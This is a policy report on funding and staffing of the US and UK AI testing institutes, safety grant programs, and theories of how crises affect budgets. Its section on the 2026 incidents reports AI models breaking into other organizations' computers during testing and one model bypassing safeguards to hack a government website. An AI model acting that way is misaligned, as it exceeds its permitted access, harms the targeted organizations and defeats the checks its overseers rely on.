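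The best argument against moving the center is that these agencies were not ready either. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power grids and other critical systems, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP. AI developers may also prefer to share unreleased models with a body that is neither a regulator nor an intelligence agency. The center can borrow expertise on weapons from other departments without joining one, and a move would interrupt its work for months while the new parent department arranged contracts, clearances and pay.

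H.R. 9363 would leave the center at NIST for now but require a study of whether to move it to another part of the Commerce Department or into a separate agency within the department. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would take the center out of NIST, authorize $100 million and have it license the private organizations that audit AI models. That bill stalled because most Democrats objected to how broadly it would override state AI laws.

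## Did the AI incidents of 2026 change budgets and staffing?

From July 2026 on, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers, and officials in London and Washington learned of this at the same time. By early December, the British government had promised its institute another £120 million. The US center's budget was still $10 million a year, and it had lost staff and had no permanent director.

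The British Budget happened to fall three months after the first disclosure, while Congress had put off its main spending decisions until after the midterm elections. This difference in timing could explain why alarm appeared to increase funding in Britain but not in the United States.

### The incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face during testing. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations, also during tests. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The worry this time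 was that hackers would use the flaws before website owners could fix them, whereas in the earlier cases the models themselves had done the hacking.

The 2026 incidents are the closest thing to an experiment on whether alarming events lead governments to expand their AI testing institutes. The two institutes do similar work on models from the same companies, and their governments learned of the incidents within days of each other. If alarming news were enough to cause growth, both should have grown.

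### Britain's October Budget

The chancellor, John Healey, announced the £120 million on 24 October, four days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) described it as an "additional" investment in testing new AI systems and developing technical standards, but did not specify how many years the money would cover. By contrast, the same announcement set out £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute and £10 million a year for work on AI and jobs.

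The period the money covers matters a good deal for staffing. If the institute received the whole sum in 2027/28, its budget would triple to £180 million and then fall back to £60 million, and its managers would be wise to spend most of the money on computing and outside grants. If the sum were spread over the three remaining years of the current spending plan, the budget would rise by two-thirds and stay there until 2030, which would make it much safer to hire permanent researchers.

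It is also unclear where the money comes from. techUK described the Budget's money for AI security and cyber defense as new, and the money for quantum technology as repackaged existing funds. It had asked for the institute's increase, so it had a reason to celebrate, but its frankness about quantum makes its judgment more credible. Still, the Treasury's announcement does not rule out that it added £120 million to the institute's plan and asked the Cabinet Office, the institute's parent department since July, to find part of that from other programs.

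Ministers gave economic and security reasons for the package. The Treasury argued that Britain would benefit economically from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand new threats, and that managing the risks would give investors confidence. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke of cyberattacks, biological risks and the danger of relying entirely on foreign technology. Narayan, Healey and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, mentioned no particular incident in the statements the Treasury published.

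A smaller item in the Budget is better evidence that the incidents had an effect. The government set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents (Professional Security, 2026). A chancellor would probably not have funded such a unit before that summer. The PHP flaws probably came too late to influence the figures, since websites were going offline only two days before Healey's announcement.

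techUK made its request for the institute in September, after the first disclosures. But it had also asked for financial support to help smaller companies adopt AI and for a tax credit for investment in open-source AI, and it got neither. An association that makes many requests will usually see some of them granted, so techUK's success with this one does not show that the request made the difference.

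### Who else got money

The institute received less than a third of the new British money for AI security.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats with AI, and developing medical countermeasures |
| UK institute | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
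| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to defend against cyberattacks |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to rogue agents |

The first four items add up to £415 million, which is techUK's total for AI security. techUK put the whole AI package, including support for British companies, chip design and local adoption, at more than £700 million. The institute's money was a modest part of a larger plan for economic growth, as it was in 2023 and 2025.

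Some of the recipients will compete with the institute for staff. The rogue agent unit and the Cyber Shield will both need people who understand how AI agents behave. Few such people work in government, and the new bodies could easily recruit them from the institute, which would not increase the total number of specialists in government.

The biosecurity initiative includes £100 million for a new laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits cost the companies much less than their face value, which is based on the prices they set for their own models. The credits will also make a public laboratory depend on the firms whose models caused that summer's incidents.

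### What Congress decided after July

The first official response in Washington came at a House hearing on 22 July, a day after OpenAI's disclosure. Representative Obernolte and Michael Kratsios agreed there that the center needed more resources, though neither could provide them.

Congress's first spending decision after the incidents came six weeks later, when it passed a continuing resolution that kept the center's funding at the previous year's rate. President Trump signed the resolution on 2 September, and it funds the government until 11 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Legislators wanted to avoid a spending fight before the midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

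The House's spending bill could not reflect the incidents either, because the appropriations committee had finished its version by May. The Senate's draft could reflect them, since the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published it on 12 November, more than three months after the Hugging Face disclosure. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the draft ended a long delay over the science agencies' budgets. Senators were generally more generous to science than the House, proposing modest increases for the National Science Foundation and NASA's science programs, where the House committee had backed cuts of 20 and 17 percent respectively.

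NIST would get $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The summary mentions AI among the fields the money would support but has no separate figure for the center, and there is no verified figure from the accompanying explanatory statement either.

NIST's 2026 budget was about $1.2 billion excluding earmarks, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). The Senate's draft would cut that amount only slightly if the draft contains no earmarks, while the president's request would cut it by 28 percent. Even the Senate's figure leaves little room for the $27 million requested for the center.

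Congress had a faster way to help, because a continuing resolution can include "anomalies", exceptions that give a program more than last year's rate or change a rule. In late November the White House sent Congress a list of anomalies it wanted in the next continuing resolution. It asked for $5 billion for Golden Dome, a missile defense program, and more than $21 billion for two Navy submarine programs, IBTimes UK reported. CBS News also mentioned NASA's Artemis moon program and a provision on hemp products, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) mentioned wildfire suppression.

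None of these reports mentions the center, but they describe only part of the list, and a reporter could easily overlook a request for $17 million. If the White House did leave the center out, then four months after the Hugging Face attack it passed up a chance to get the increase it had itself proposed, even though the list included an item on hemp.

### Where the 2027 money stands

By 2 December negotiators were working toward another stopgap, which would last into late March, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits*. The main obstacle was the war in Iran. Many Democrats wanted to bar the use of federal money for offensive operations there, and Republicans were considering some restriction in exchange for new munitions. None of the reports list AI testing among the disputed subjects. The center's increase therefore seems to face no opposition,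 which is good for the center, but nobody is holding up a deal to get it.

CBS News reported that Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, preferred an extension only until February, which would let the incoming Democratic majorities write the final bills. Tom Cole, the committee's Republican chairman, told Bloomberg he would still like a package that runs to the end of the fiscal year in September. If that package were a continuing resolution, the center would probably stay at $10 million for a fourth year.

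Even a favorable decision in March would come halfway through the fiscal year, leaving NIST only six months to fill its 34 proposed posts. NIST could probably spend more of the increase on contracts and equipment than on new testers in 2027.

In the meantime, the center may have less money than before the incidents, because its Technology Modernization Fund loan period ended on 30 September. Since then it has had only stopgap funding, unless it saved some of the loan or NIST has found money elsewhere.

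### A new name and no permanent director

The most visible change at the center was its name. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and by early November the center had its present name. The renaming resulted from a general change in official vocabulary and brought no new money.

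Chris Fall, who had replaced Collin Burns as director in April, resigned after a few months. The Associated Press reported that NIST's head has since also served as acting director, and that other staff have left, but it didn't say how many. Losing even three or four experienced testers would be serious for a team of perhaps 30 people.

The lack of a permanent director may hurt the center more than a flat budget. Candidates for senior technical jobs usually want to know who they will work for and whether that person will stay, and the center has lost two directors since April. The acting director also runs NIST and has little time to recruit. If Congress approved the $27 million, the center would need a permanent director before it could spend the money well.

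### Before and after

| Measure | June 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's budget | £60 million a year, planned | The same, plus £120 million over an unstated period |
| UK institute's technical staff | More than 100 | No newer count |
| US center's appropriation | Up to $10 million a year | The same rate, under a stopgap law |
| US center's loan money | About $5 million a year | None known |
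| US center's staff | Roughly 30, inferred from a press estimate | Some departures, number unknown |
| US center's director | Chris Fall | Vacant, with NIST's head acting |

Britain changed its funding after the incidents, but the United States did not. The table supports almost no conclusion about staffing. There is no British staff count from after the Budget, and it is almost certainly too early for a useful one. The incidents cannot fully explain the American departures, because the center had been losing leaders since the spring.

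### Why the comparison proves little

Two countries are too few for a test, especially when they approve budgets so differently. The timing also made a response easier in Britain, where Healey was preparing a Budget while the incidents were in the news. If OpenAI had made its disclosure in November, he would not have had a similar opportunity for a year. In the United States, the president's request for 2027 and the House committee's bill were both complete before July. Only the September stopgap and the Senate's draft came afterward, and Congress designed the stopgap to postpone decisions.

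The budget schedule explains why the center had not received a full appropriation by December, but it is a weaker explanation for why the center did not get even a smaller increase. The White House was able to ask for billions of dollars outside the normal schedule when it cared enough about a program, and NIST's director could have moved a smaller amount to the center after notifying Congress.

Politics changed in both countries at about the same time. Britain got a new prime minister in July and had a new chancellor for the October Budget. New chancellors like to announce something of their own, and this one spent hundreds of millions of pounds on AI projects unconnected with the incidents. He might have given the institute more money in a quiet year. American legislators were campaigning for the midterms, then choosing new leaders and arguing about a war. Without those distractions, the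 same hearing might have led to an amendment that provided funding.

The American result still counts against expecting the next incident to persuade Congress by itself. The Hugging Face attack was dramatic, an influential Republican and the president's science adviser both responded sympathetically within a day, and the president had already proposed an increase. Even so, more than four months later, no additional money had come to light. The British result is less informative, because many other things could have produced the £120 million.

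### Did attention move control instead?

Some observers believe the incidents shifted the US government's decisions on AI toward the White House and security officials. In early October, Trump named four people to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so the president could create it without a vote in Congress.

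Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that officials at the center have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Other critics feared that officials might alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry.

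The 2026 spending deal barred agencies from using funds to relocate offices or employees without congressional approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. This may explain the informality, since the center's officials can brief the White House without an office move or congressional approval. The informal arrangement also gives Congress less to inspect than a formal transfer would.

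Spending on export controls supports the same reading less than it first seems to. The Senate's draft would give $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces those controls. The bureau had $235 million in 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*. The proposed increase of about $179 million is almost 18 times the center's appropriation. But the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* shows that House appropriators had also decided by May to increase the bureau's funding, so the incidents cannot have started the push for more money. The bureau also controls exports of many technologies besides AI.

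The dates also weaken the broader claim. The White House removed the center's director in April, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, both before OpenAI disclosed anything. The incidents probably sped up a change that was already under way, and they gave the president a reason to make it more official. The Associated Press linked his new policies to a different event, the resignation of an Anthropic engineer who warned about the dangers of AI.

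Some of the testing is also moving to the companies. In September, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in which they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that they have since promised to do both by the end of 2026 and want an independent committee to begin overseeing the work by 31 January 2027. The plan needs no appropriation, which makes it attractive to an administration that dislikes both regulation and domestic spending. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role would be left for government testing.

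Some people are more hopeful about the White House's involvement. They told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. The UK institute's history gives this some support. Direct access to the prime minister helped it recruit in 2023, and in July 2026 it moved to the Cabinet Office, near the center of government, three months before it got its £120 million. But the British government backed the move with money, and the White House could do the same by pressing appropriators for the $27 million it has already requested.

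## What has won public money for safety research outside the institutes?

A government that wants more AI safety research can pay universities and nonprofits to do it instead of hiring its own researchers. Such grants are easier to create than posts at an institute because a minister can announce a sum at a summit, spend it once, share the cost with private donors and leave the hiring to universities. A small staff can also give away a lot of money. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and has roughly 70 full-time-equivalent staff working on it, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

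Grants cannot replace testers who have access to unreleased models and classified information, but they do train people whom the institutes may later hire.

### Private money after an expert meeting

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference, a meeting of leading AI researchers, in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015, according to its *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). Elon Musk took part, and by 15 January he had given the institute $10 million. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he explained in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). He was referring to an open letter that many of them had signed.

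Musk was already persuaded before the meeting, since he advised CSER, a Cambridge research center on existential risk. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical research. The organizers soon called for proposals, aiming to allocate $6 million, and published a document on research priorities alongside the call, according to Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million, according to Business Insider's *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help ensure*. By August the Future of Life Institute (2015) had chosen 37 teams to share $7 million, or about $190,000 each, in a process that took less than eight months.

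### The US National Science Foundation

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $5 million grant to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a public agency that funds much of American university research. NSF was to distribute the money through a program on machine learning safety, supporting what Open Philanthropy describes as "foundational research projects." NSF published the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, on 27 February 2023. It sought research on systems that stay reliable in extreme events and on ways to detect unsafe behavior.

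In June 2024 NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects (Cooper, 2024). If all of Open Philanthropy's $5 million went to these projects, the foundation provided almost half of the money.

The pause letter came out three weeks after the call for proposals, so it cannot have prompted the program. ChatGPT had been available for three months by the time of the call, but NSF would have had to agree terms with a foundation and write the call in those months, so the partners probably started before ChatGPT's release. It is unclear which of them proposed the program.

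Open Philanthropy's money probably led to public money, because NSF created a dedicated program for the subject and seems to have paid a large share of the grants. But NSF has since archived the call, which had only two deadlines, so researchers who want to continue the work will have to find support elsewhere.

### Grants from the UK institute

The UK institute has run two main grant programs. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced up to £8.5 million in Systemic Safety Grants for research on how systems society depends on, such as health care and energy, could cope with AI. The program continued after a change of government, and the institute opened applications that October with UKRI, the public research funder.

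The Alignment Project is larger and depends more on private partners. It supports research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million and a coalition that included Canada's institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders. By February 2026 new partners had helped bring the total to £27 million, according to the UK institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the additional money.

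The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and helped those teams improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty applications, fewer than one in 13, won grants. One grant went to a group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems.

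Ministers announced the grants at the AI Impact Summit in India and promised a second round for that summer, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August the UK AI Security Institute had closed applications and thought it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

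That was only weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' attacks, when attention to AI safety was unusually high. The government had also just moved the institute to another department, which may have disrupted its plans.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research that might not otherwise happen. David Dalrymple conceived and directed its £59 million Safeguarded AI program, according to *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'*. He wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AIs within limits set for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. Researchers would use mathematical models of that job to help calculate how safe the arrangement was.

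ARIA published the program's thesis in early 2024, a few months after the Bletchley summit, but Dalrymple's job explains the program better than the summit. He had a ready proposal and worked for an agency that could pay for it, so he did not need to persuade a minister first. The program's £59 million is almost as much as the UK institute's annual budget.

ARIA's freedom also lets it change course quickly. By April 2025 it had nine British research teams working on safety guarantees for particular uses of AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That June it was advertising £18 million for a single organization to lead the machine-learning part of the program, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). By the end of the year it had moved its efforts away from that part.

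Nora Ammann has since taken over from Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. Researchers could apply at any time under a 2026 call, but ARIA reserved the right to make no awards in a given round. The £59 million is therefore better evidence of what ARIA intended to spend than of what researchers have received.

### Canada's program with CIFAR

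Canada set aside C$27 million for outside research, equal to more than half the C$50 million it had promised its AI institute. The money went to CIFAR, a research charity in Toronto that has helped run the national AI strategy since 2017. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* dates the funding agreement to the last quarter of 2024, when the institute opened.

CIFAR gave an economic reason for the program, saying that doubts about safety were keeping Canadian businesses from adopting AI. Its directors planned to start with current and emerging risks rather than AI's possible threat to humanity's survival, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025).

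Spending began slowly. In June 2025 CIFAR announced ten one-year grants of C$100,000, each of which could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Its awards that year totalled C$2.4 million (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*), less than a tenth of the C$27 million.

Canada also promised C$1 million to Britain's Alignment Project. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* linked the decision to the government's wish for AI to be both developed responsibly and adopted quickly. Four Canadian projects have since joined, with funding of up to C$165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

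### AI Forge, the American program of 2026

On 1 June 2026 NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced AI Forge, a program they developed with the US center. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists three subjects for university teams: understanding how AI systems reach decisions, keeping them under control and defending them against attacks.

The proposal dated from almost a year earlier, when President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a program on these subjects and named all three agencies (DARPA, 2026). In January 2026, eight leading AI companies joined officials from defense and intelligence agencies at a workshop that helped decide the research questions. The workshop is a good example of a meeting of experts that influenced a public program, but the White House had asked for the program six months before.

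AI Forge's budget has no verified total. DARPA expected to pay between $750,000 and $3 million per project for up to a year, according to Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026). The first round was limited to $1.5 million per project. In August, 129 institutions were taking part but no project had started, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. The nonprofit Riverside Research handles applications and contracts, so the agencies need few extra staff.

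### What came before the money

| Program | Salience event shortly before | Ready proposal | Private contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2023 | Release of ChatGPT | Probably | $5 million from Open Philanthropy |
| ARIA, 2024 | Bletchley summit | Yes, from the program's director | None known |
| Systemic Safety Grants, 2024 | Seoul summit | Unclear | None known |
| Canada and CIFAR, 2024 | None obvious | Unclear, but CIFAR already ran related programs | None known |
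| Alignment Project, 2025 | None obvious | Unclear | £5.6 million from OpenAI, plus other gifts |
| AI Forge, 2026 | None obvious | Yes, in the AI Action Plan | Expertise; models and computing planned |

Summits gave ministers an occasion to announce grants, but there is little sign that any of these programs began because of a sudden alarm. All of them began before the disclosures of July 2026. UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats* lists many items in Britain's October package, including money for biosecurity and general AI research, but no new grant program for alignment. The UK institute could still use part of its extra £120 million to fund one.

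*A genealogy of AI safety*, a history based on 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, found that money and researchers' attention rarely move together, and that one usually follows the other by years. Researchers' attention is different from public alarm, but these delays are another reason not to attribute a grant to whatever was in the news that month.

Private money was not necessary either, since Canada and ARIA started their programs without any known donors. It is hard to tell whether private gifts to the Alignment Project added to public spending or replaced it. The average grant was about £450,000, so OpenAI's £5.6 million could have paid for 12 extra projects, or it could have let the institute spend the same amount of its own budget on something else.

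Companies are now offering computing as well as cash. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British safety researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*. That averages $50 million a year, more than the total for the first round of the Alignment Project. But universities would still need grants to pay the people who use the computing.

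### How much do governments and donors spend?

A reasonable estimate for grants in 2025 is about $600 million, nearly all of it private. The donors in the *AI safety funder bulletin* account for roughly $550 million. The public programs above, excluding AI Forge, total about $160 million, including some private money. Spread over four years, they would add around $40 million a year. Since 2023, governments have therefore promised less than a third as much through these programs as private donors gave in 2025 alone.

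The private figure includes AI safety grants for training and policy work as well as research. Many of the entries are guesses, and the same money can appear twice when one fund gives to another.

The bulletin's entries for 2026 add up to a forecast of about $1.8 billion. This includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $250 million from OpenAI's foundation, which gave nothing for AI safety the year before. The $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, comes from doubling its growth in the first half of the year.

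Earlier estimates were far lower. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites about $40 million in 2019 from donors in the effective altruism movement, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. Spending has probably grown more than tenfold since then, although the estimates use different definitions.

Private funding for AI safety may grow. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that philanthropists could eventually spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes, and models how much might reach AI safety. One percent of that spending would be $370 million to $1 billion a year.

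The $600 million excludes the government institutes' own staff, most donated computing, and the safety research that AI companies pay for themselves, which may well be larger. Public research under other names is harder to classify. NSF and NIST gave $20 million to a Maryland-led institute for "trustworthy AI", whose latest small grants cover subjects from safer drones to AI policy in local government (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*). A broad definition of AI safety would include all of this work, but one limited to catastrophic risks from advanced AI would exclude most of it.

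### Do private donors set public priorities?

Private donors have so much more money for AI safety than governments do that a public agency may find their offers hard to refuse. If a foundation offers to pay half the cost of research on one subject, the agency may spend public money on it that would otherwise have gone to a different subject, and no legislator has to approve that choice. Critics cited by Politico made a similar complaint about the advisers Open Philanthropy paid for in Congress.

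A further problem with gifts from AI companies is that the companies are helping to pay for research on the safety of their own products. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported the two companies' gifts "amid questions over digital sovereignty", meaning a country's control over the technology it relies on. OpenAI answers that no single organization can make advanced AI safe, so independent researchers should be able to pursue ideas outside the leading companies (OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*).

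Defenders of co-funding usually argue that public agencies choose the projects. One NSF award supported by Open Philanthropy had to meet the agency's normal standards of intellectual merit and wider benefit, according to the abstract on GrantEngine. The UK institute judged applications on criteria such as relevance, feasibility and the strength of the team.

This is a good answer to the charge that donors pick winners. It is a weaker answer to the charge that they set priorities, because reviewers can choose only among proposals that fit the call, and donors may have influenced the call's subject before anyone applied. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* also allowed partners to consider funding projects above the usual £1 million limit, which could give them a more direct say in which projects are funded.

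The Alignment Project's advisory board shows how hard it is to keep funders, advisers and recipients apart. Yoshua Bengio is a member, and his nonprofit, LawZero, won one of the 60 grants, though there is no evidence that he took part in that decision. Another member works at Google DeepMind, and a third, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Because the field is small, a funder that refused advice from everyone with such ties would lose many of the people best able to judge the work. The funder could still publish who stepped aside from which decisions.

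Private influence could remain even if an agency refused private money. AI companies helped choose AI Forge's research questions, and could do so without paying for the grants. An agency would have more control if its own scientists wrote the call for proposals before it approached donors. Donors could then support the subject or decline, but could not choose it.

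## What does research say about attention, crises and budgets?

Two institutes and one summer of incidents are too little evidence to show whether alarm leads to bigger budgets. Political scientists and economists have studied the same question using thousands of floods, storms, elections and diseases. They found that news coverage can change the outcome of a close decision, and that organized groups can probably steer some public money toward their cause. But voters give politicians little credit for preventing harm, and preventing harm is most of what a government AI institute does.

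### Four theories and what would count against them

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". Experts know about a problem before the public does. Then something alarming happens, and the public notices and expects a quick solution. Enthusiasm fades once people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, and their attention moves to another problem. Downs added that agencies founded during the enthusiastic stage often outlast it. His account would fit AI badly if public attention stayed high for many years, or if the institutes shrank as soon as news coverage declined. The UK institute fits it well so far, since it hired most of its technical staff after interest in the Bletchley summit had faded.

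*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, draws on interviews with people who worked on American health and transportation policy. Kingdon argued that policy changes when officials recognize a problem, specialists already have a workable proposal, and the politics are favorable. He called the short period when all three conditions hold a "policy window". On this view, advocates should prepare a proposal years ahead and wait for a problem they can attach it to.

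Kingdon's theory is hard to test because anyone can explain a failure afterward by saying that the political will was missing. A fair test requires someone to judge the conditions before knowing the result. In July 2026 an observer in Washington could reasonably have said that a window was open for the US center. The attack on Hugging Face was the problem, the president's $27 million request was the proposal, and influential people in Congress and the White House had voiced support, but no money followed. A defender of Kingdon could answer that the appropriators never had the will, which is probably true but comes close to restating the result it is meant to explain.

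In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest that worse is coming, and that officials and the public learn about at nearly the same time. The Hugging Face attack broadly fits this definition. Birkland compared several kinds of disaster and found that the response depends heavily on who is ready to use the event. An organized community of scientists and engineers pressed Congress for better earthquake preparation, while hurricanes had no group of advocates as strong. His theory would be weakened if similar events produced the same response with or without organized advocates. However, he relied largely on testimony at congressional hearings, which is better evidence of attention than of funding.

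*The Politics of Attention* (2005), by Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, argues that officials can follow only a few problems at once, so they leave most budgets close to last year's. When a neglected problem gets their attention, they make a large correction. Voting rules and committee procedures add to the delay, because pressure has to build up before it overcomes them. A program's budget should therefore barely move for years and then jump, a pattern researchers can check with a single number.

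### Measuring a budget that barely moves and then jumps

To test the claim, researchers calculate how much spending on each program changed from one year to the next, as a percentage after inflation. They then pool the changes from many programs over several decades. If each change were the sum of many small, independent influences, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner instead expected a tall, narrow peak of tiny changes, few moderate ones, and more very large ones than a bell curve would have. Kurtosis measures how far the data depart from the bell curve in this way:

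k = [ (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)⁴ ] ÷ [ (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² ]²

Here xᵢ is one year's percentage change, x̄ is the average change, and n is the number of changes. The fourth power gives a big jump far more weight than a small one. Dividing by the square of the variance lets researchers compare calm budgets with volatile ones. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a higher figure means more extreme changes.

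In an invented example, Agency A starts with $10 million and gets small increases for nine years, then a large one in the tenth. Its average change is 5 percent.

| Agency A's yearly change (invented) | Number of years | Difference from the average | Squared | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | −4 | 16 | 256 |
| 2% | 3 | −3 | 9 | 81 |
| 3% | 3 | −2 | 4 | 16 |
| 32% | 1 | 27 | 729 | 531,441 |
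| Average over ten years | – | 0 | 81.6 | 53,250 |

Its kurtosis is 53,250 ÷ 81.6², or about 8.0. Agency B, also invented, starts with the same $10 million and gets increases of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 percent. Its average change is also 5 percent, but the squared differences average 6 and the fourth powers average 70.8, so its kurtosis is 70.8 ÷ 6², or about 2.0. Both agencies end up with about $16 million, but kurtosis reflects the different paths their budgets took, which matter to a manager who has to plan hiring.

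Ten changes are far too few for a real test. In a sample that small, kurtosis cannot exceed about 8.1, however large the jump, so researchers pool many programs. Many also use L-kurtosis, a variant that depends less on a few extreme values. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Baumgartner and their colleagues found the pattern of small changes and occasional large ones in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary.

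This is good evidence that budgets jump, but it does little to explain why. A jump may follow an accident, an election or a decision to move a program between departments. Percentages can also be misleading for a young agency. An institute that starts with no budget has no percentage change in its first year, and the $27 million request for the US center would be a 170 percent increase but add only $17 million.

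The center's flat appropriation looks like the quiet years that Jones and Baumgartner describe, and the UK institute's extra £120 million looks like a jump, but so few numbers would fit almost any theory.

### News coverage and disaster relief

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day as a school shooting near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, a similar storm had made the evening news. Two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, and its victims got relief.

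Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) used this pair to introduce *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, a study of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19 percent of them. Severe disasters get both more coverage and more aid, so simply comparing covered and uncovered disasters would have been misleading. The researchers needed something that changed the coverage without changing the need for aid.

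The study used the Olympic Games, which take up news time but have nothing to do with how badly a flood hurts people in another country. Economists call such an outside influence an instrumental variable. The study also recorded how many minutes the networks gave to their top three stories in the 40 days after each disaster. If relief falls when there is a lot of unrelated news, the lost coverage is the likely reason.

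A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 5 or 6 points less likely to get relief. It had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as a disaster on an ordinary day. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg thought coverage was unlikely to raise the chance of relief by more than about 16 points. But for disasters that the networks would cover only when little else was happening, they estimated an increase of around 70 points, with a wide margin of error. Coverage matters most for mid-sized disasters, because a catastrophic earthquake gets relief whether or not it is on television, and a small landslide almost never does.

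Even if the Games also distracted officials directly, that is probably not the main reason relief fell, because the drop was just as large when the researchers left out the four most political Olympics.

The US center's small, unopposed increase may be one of those in-between cases, and the midterm elections and the war in Iran may have kept it out of the news, much as the Olympics did with floods. Coverage also favors some dangers over others. The networks reported on about 30 percent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5 percent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Similarly, a model that breaks into a company's computers is newsworthy in a way that a gradual improvement in models' knowledge of biological weapons is not, although the institutes have to test for both.

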